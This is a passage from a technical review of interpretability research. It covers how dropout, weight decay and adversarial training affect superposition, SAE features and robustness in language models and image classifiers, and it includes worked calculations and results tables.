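Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes compensate when a single attention head is deleted, even on ordinary training text. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes more than replaced what was missing. They identified two causes, neither of which requires a backup copy of the head. One was a small set of neurons that stopped erasing information, much like the MLP layers above. The other was the final normalization step, which divides the model's hidden vector by its size. If deleting a head makes that vector smaller, normalization enlarges everything that is left.

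Dropout may discourage this kind of erasure. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, and they suggest that dropout may explain the difference, because both designs include it after the attention and MLP layers.

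A short calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose one layer writes a value of 1 and the next layer cancels whatever it receives, so the two outputs sum to zero when there is no dropout. If dropout at a rate of 0.1 is applied after both layers, the cancelling value is missing in 10% of cases and slightly too large in the rest, which leaves an average squared error of about 0.12. A network could avoid this noise by not writing the value at all.

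Patrawala and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the seven families differ in many other ways. A model whose design includes dropout may also have been trained with the rate set to zero. Training the same model with and without dropout would settle the question, but the runs would have to be long enough for the cancellation to develop. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had only begun to appear by 21%.

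### What developers use in pretraining

The toy results on dropout matter for a language model only if its developers used dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* says that large language models are generally trained without it, and gives LLaMA (2023) as its example. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was also trained without dropout.

Weight decay appears to be more common. Patrawala and colleagues mention it in the training of OLMo, where the cancellation between layers grew stronger despite it. The BERT and Pythia models trained for the dropout study also used regularized AdamW, following published recipes.

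None of these sources gives settings for models released in 2025 or 2026, so they don't show what current developers do. If a model was pretrained without dropout, the earlier dropout results could not explain how its features first formed, but those on weight decay and random initialization could still apply. Developers can also add dropout during fine-tuning. The dropout study used rates of 0.1 and 0.15 to fine-tune its BERT models for question answering and inference, even those pretrained without dropout.

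### No matched comparison of SAE features

No published study appears to have trained language models that differ only in dropout or weight decay and compared their SAE features or the interpretability of their neurons. Bereska and colleagues varied dropout and counted SAE features, but only in small networks that computed parity. Liu and colleagues measured superposition in full-sized language models, but they used already released models instead of training their own.

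Some recent work is related but doesn't answer the question. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares the SAE features of language models before and after pruning, which removes weights after training. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) varies a weight penalty on the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged.

Any such comparison would also have to account for variation between SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two SAEs trained on the same activations share some features, while others have no close counterpart. Many of the unmatched features are still interpretable. A researcher who fitted one SAE to a model with dropout and another to a model without it would therefore find differences even if dropout had no effect. Fitting several SAEs to each model would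 show how much variation to expect between SAEs, and training each model from several random starts would show how much to expect from initialization.

Jedryszek and Crook's method, which adds a small L2 penalty on the SAE's weights, could reduce this variation. On Pythia-70M, the penalty increased the share of features that appeared with all three random seeds. It also roughly doubled how often researchers could steer the model by changing a feature, while the average interpretability score stayed about the same. A comparison of language models would need to use the same penalty for every SAE.

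The cancellation between layers could also distort the feature counts, because an SAE fitted to a single layer picks up features that the next layer erases. If dropout discourages a model from writing such features, a model trained without dropout would appear to hold more features at that layer than one trained with it, even if both passed the same number on to later layers. Counting only the features that survive the next layer would avoid this problem.

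## Does robustness to perturbation make features more interpretable?

Researchers have compared feature counts in otherwise similar image classifiers for one training choice, adversarial training. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network fail. For example, changes too small to see can make a classifier label a photo of a truck as a car. In adversarial training, developers generate such examples throughout training and include them in the loss, so that the network learns to resist them.

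Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could contribute to networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Superposition makes each feature's output respond slightly to many unrelated input features, so an attacker can shift that output by changing all of them at once. If this is right, adversarial training should reduce superposition, and perhaps make features easier to interpret. Noise and dropout also perturb a network during training, so they might do the same.

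### Random and chosen perturbations

Suppose the readout for one feature overlaps with k other features. Each overlap has size ε, and some are positive while others are negative. If each of those k inputs changes by δ, the readout changes by the sum of k terms of size εδ. When the signs of the changes are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical total is

εδ√k

An attacker can instead match the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, so that all the terms add up:

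εδk

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the typical random total is 0.05 and the chosen total is 0.5. A bias of −0.2 blocks nearly all the random totals but only reduces the chosen total to 0.3. The negative biases that keep superposition from causing much error on ordinary inputs therefore give little protection against an attacker.

Researchers often limit the length of a perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If the attacker can also change the feature itself, a perturbation of length η can move the readout of a full-strength feature by at most η/√C, where C is the feature's capacity. This maximum is η without superposition, 1.41η for a feature in an opposite pair and 1.58η for one in a pentagon. Each readout becomes only moderately more vulnerable, but the same perturbation can move many readouts at once.

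### Superposition and vulnerability in the toy autoencoder

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the hypothesis in toy autoencoders with 100 equally important features and 20 neurons. They trained 30 networks on features that ranged from always active to active in 10% of inputs. As expected, networks trained on sparser features had more superposition. Gorton and Lewis then attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input.

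Vulnerability rose with superposition. When Gorton and Lewis used the type of attack that Elhage and colleagues had derived directly from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer outputs above the ReLU's threshold.

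Part of this correlation follows from how the measure is defined. If the features are spread evenly over the hidden dimensions and there is no ReLU, the network can amplify a perturbation by at most ‖W‖²_F/m, which is also the formula for features per dimension. The ReLU weakens this link but doesn't remove it.

Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed opposite pairs, and Gorton and Lewis did not explain why. It may be because each feature in such a pair overlaps only with its partner, and the ReLU usually sets the partner's output to zero, so the attacker has fewer outputs to disturb.

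They also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition, by training networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large with adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found a similar reduction, but they needed attack vectors 80% as long as the input vector to eliminate superposition completely.

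As with dropout, both measures would also fall if the weights merely shrank. Adversarial training could favour smaller weights because they amplify perturbations less. Gorton and Lewis found that features were arranged very similarly with and without adversarial training, as they would be if the weights shrank uniformly. A count that ignores scale, like the one Guo and colleagues used, would show whether the robust networks held fewer features.

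### Fewer features in some networks, more in others

Gorton and Lewis tested larger networks using versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They put the activations from the network's four main stages on a standard scale and fitted SAEs to them. With the same number of SAE features active, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation.

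One alternative explanation is that activations in the robust networks vary in fewer directions. If a layer's activations filled only eight dimensions, an SAE with eight active features could reconstruct them well even if many features overlapped in that space. Shi and colleagues also caution that the comparison does not test for confounds like this.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacks activated more SAE features. An attack with many small steps raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference could cause this increase, but an SAE might also use more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations.

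Bereska and colleagues tested the hypothesis on more networks and found that adversarial training could also increase the number of effective features. They trained simple fully connected networks (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images. They also trained ResNet-18 at several widths on CIFAR-10.

| Network and task | Change in effective features with adversarial training |
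|---|---|
| MLPs and CNNs, two classes | Increase, up to twice as many |
| MLPs and CNNs, three classes | Increase under weak attacks, then decrease under strong ones |
| MLPs and CNNs, ten classes | Decrease of up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Decrease of up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Increase, up to four times as many |

The result also depended on width. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons or filters lost features on every task, while the widest ones gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues propose that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while those without it drop features.

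To test this, they calculated how fast each network's feature count changed as the training attacks became stronger, relative to its count without adversarial training. This slope fell by 0.745 ± 0.122 for each step up in the number of classes (z = −6.14) and rose by 0.220 ± 0.037 per unit of log width in single-layer networks (z = 5.90). In ResNet-18 it rose by 31.0 ± 2.0 per unit of log width, though this estimate comes from only four widths.

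The direction of these effects is more convincing than their precision. Bereska and colleagues pooled counts from clean and attacked images of the same networks, and if the analysis treated these as independent, the reported uncertainties are too small. They also weighted each layer by its parameter count. About three quarters of ResNet-18's parameters are in its last stage, where feature counts grew, so its overall slope mostly describes that stage. The results were less consistent for MLPs (p ≈ 0.09) than for CNNs (p < 0.02), and some two-class MLPs had fewer features than three-class ones.

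The counting method adds further uncertainty. As in their other experiments, the count can change because activations become larger or more evenly spread, even if the network gains or loses no features. SAEs can also produce features that the network doesn't use, and an SAE fitted to one layer can miss features spread over several. Bereska and colleagues therefore describe their count as a proxy for the complexity of a representation.

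### Do the results conflict?

Both papers could be right, because Gorton and Lewis mostly studied networks with little spare capacity. Their toy autoencoders had five features per neuron, and their ResNet-18 networks had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. Under Bereska and colleagues' explanation, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in such networks.

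The number of effective features can also rise without more superposition. If the count in a layer of 512 neurons doubled from 50 to 100, every feature could still have its own dimension. The increases in wide networks are therefore good evidence against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but weaker evidence against the idea that overlap makes networks vulnerable. Measuring effective features, SAE reconstruction error and the overlap between feature directions in the same networks would make the two sets of results easier to compare.

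In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) avoided SAEs by studying the final layer of classifiers. They treated each class as a feature, so they could read its direction from the weights. In their toy task, a network received evidence for k classes, compressed it into m dimensions and had to report the class with the most evidence. With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. Accuracy under attack fell quickly as more classes shared each dimension.

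| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy under attack with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Having more classes can't explain most of the drop in accuracy, though it could by itself make the task easier to attack, because the top two classes tend to be closer together. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% accuracy, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%. The successful attacks also closely matched the direction that Stevinson and colleagues had calculated from the overlaps between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

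In image classifiers, however, removing the bottleneck did little to stop attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and tested them on clean images, attacked images, and images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with corruptions |
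|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

With two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded on most images. The attacks must therefore have exploited other weaknesses, possibly including superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey and consider how common this mechanism is in deep networks an open question.

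Stevinson and colleagues also found that weight decay can increase overlap. When they raised the decay strength from 0.1 to 2.0 in vision transformers without a bottleneck, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance before the output fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In the toy autoencoder, by contrast, decay reduces overlap by removing rare features. A classifier can't remove one of ten equally common classes without losing accuracy, so stronger decay may crowd the classes into fewer dimensions instead. The correlation describes how the attacks work but doesn't show that more of them succeeded.

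### Why robust image models look more readable

The idea that robust networks are easier to interpret is older than this research on superposition. Gorton and Lewis cite *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Logan Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that neurons in adversarially trained image models correspond more closely to concepts people recognize. Other researchers found that the input gradients of robust models, which show how changing each pixel would affect the output, follow meaningful parts of the image more closely.

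Reduced superposition could explain only part of why robust models are more interpretable. If they were more interpretable only because they had fewer features, adversarial training should reduce the feature count in every network, but Bereska and colleagues found that it increased the count in some. They suggest that adversarial training might replace shortcuts that people can't interpret with richer features closer to human concepts, or that only networks short of capacity become more interpretable. They did not measure interpretability, so they couldn't test either idea.

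Readable gradients and readable neurons also need separate explanations. A gradient describes the effect of the whole network and stays the same if a hidden layer and the weights around it rotate together. Training can make the gradient clearer by removing weights on unreliable pixels, much as random input noise did in the bilinear digit classifiers, without making any neuron specialize.

In the toy autoencoder, adversarial training alone can't make neurons specialize, because rotating the hidden layer doesn't change how vulnerable the network is. The training could remove all superposition and still leave every neuron polysemantic. Hidden layers with ReLU neurons may behave differently, but testing this would require measuring how well features align with neurons before and after adversarial training.

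### Do cleaner features make a network more robust?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, studied the opposite direction by making features more monosemantic and then adding noise. They trained ResNet-18 without labels, using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. To make the features more monosemantic, they either allowed only non-negative outputs during this training or fitted an SAE afterwards. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, replacing some of the training labels at random.

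| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

These are test accuracies on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Even with 90% wrong labels, the correct label was about 11 times as common as any single wrong one, so a classifier could still learn from the labels. On CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes, the gains at 90% wrong labels were smaller, at 3.4 percentage points for the SAE and 9.2 for the non-negative features.

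The cleaner features also helped when the classifier was trained on clean images and tested on images with random noise, and they helped more as the noise got stronger. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, keeping its features non-negative raised accuracy by up to 11.9 percentage points under heavy label noise.

These gains are substantial, but sparsity could explain them as well as monosemanticity could. Both methods set many activations to exactly zero, which may make it harder for a classifier to fit wrong labels. When fine-tuned on few examples, the non-negative networks fitted their training data less closely but did better on new images, as expected from many forms of regularization. To separate the two explanations, one could compare equally sparse features that differ in how many concepts activate each neuron.

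The measure of monosemanticity doesn't distinguish between them either. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of the images that activated it came from a single class. This share was higher for the neurons most active on images that the noisy classifier got right. But a neuron that responds mainly to one class is almost by definition useful for recognizing that class, and class selectivity is a poor guide to whether a neuron represents one feature.

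They repeated the comparison in a toy model with 40 features and 20 neurons. Superposition gave better accuracy on clean data, but features without superposition did better when 90% of the labels were wrong or the inputs were noisy. Each feature was active 80% of the time, far more often than in the sparse data where superposition works well, so the test may exaggerate the harm overlap would cause with sparse features.

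Their theoretical explanation uses two features, x₁ and x₂, and asks which one is larger. It compares a neuron that carries only x₁ with one that carries x₁ − x₂, and scores how well each separates the two answers using

J = |μ₀ − μ₁|/(σ₀σ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the neuron's average values for the two answers and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations. The shared neuron scores higher with correct labels, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it scores lower when between a quarter and half of the labels are wrong.

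This reversal depends on their choice of score. Doubling a neuron's output halves J, although a linear classifier could use either version equally well. The standard Fisher ratio, R = (μ₀ − μ₁)²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), doesn't depend on scale. If the two answers are equally common and a fraction f of the labels is wrong, R becomes

(1 − 2f)²R / (1 + 2f(1 − f)R)

For any f below 1/2, label noise narrows the gap between the two neurons on this measure, but the neuron that started with the larger R still has the larger value. The experimental gains therefore need another explanation.

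### From attacks to random noise

Adversarial training and random input noise both penalize overlap, but adversarial training penalizes it much more for perturbations of the same length. For a linear readout of n inputs, a random perturbation typically has only 1/√n of the effect of the worst perturbation of that length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random perturbation would have about 1/55 of the effect.

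The image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues tested show a similar gap. In a preliminary experiment on CLIP, a large image model, they selected images that the model classified correctly until attacked. It still classified 98% of them correctly when they added random noise instead. The vision transformers kept 85% to 87% of their clean accuracy under ordinary corruptions at every bottleneck width. Crowding ten classes into two dimensions therefore lowered the networks' accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, but didn't make them noticeably more sensitive to corruption.

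Networks can also become robust to random noise without giving up superposition. A negative bias blocks most random interference, and Bricken and colleagues found that networks trained with input noise learned negative biases and sparser activations. An attacker can choose input changes whose combined interference exceeds what the bias blocks, so adversarial training creates more pressure than random noise does to reduce the overlap between features.

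Making random noise stronger wouldn't fully reproduce the effect of adversarial attacks. Gorton and Lewis used attacks a tenth as long as the input. In an autoencoder with 100 features, a random perturbation would have to be as long as the input to move a readout as far. Noise that strong would hide much of the input, so the network might drop features it could no longer detect reliably, whether or not they overlapped.
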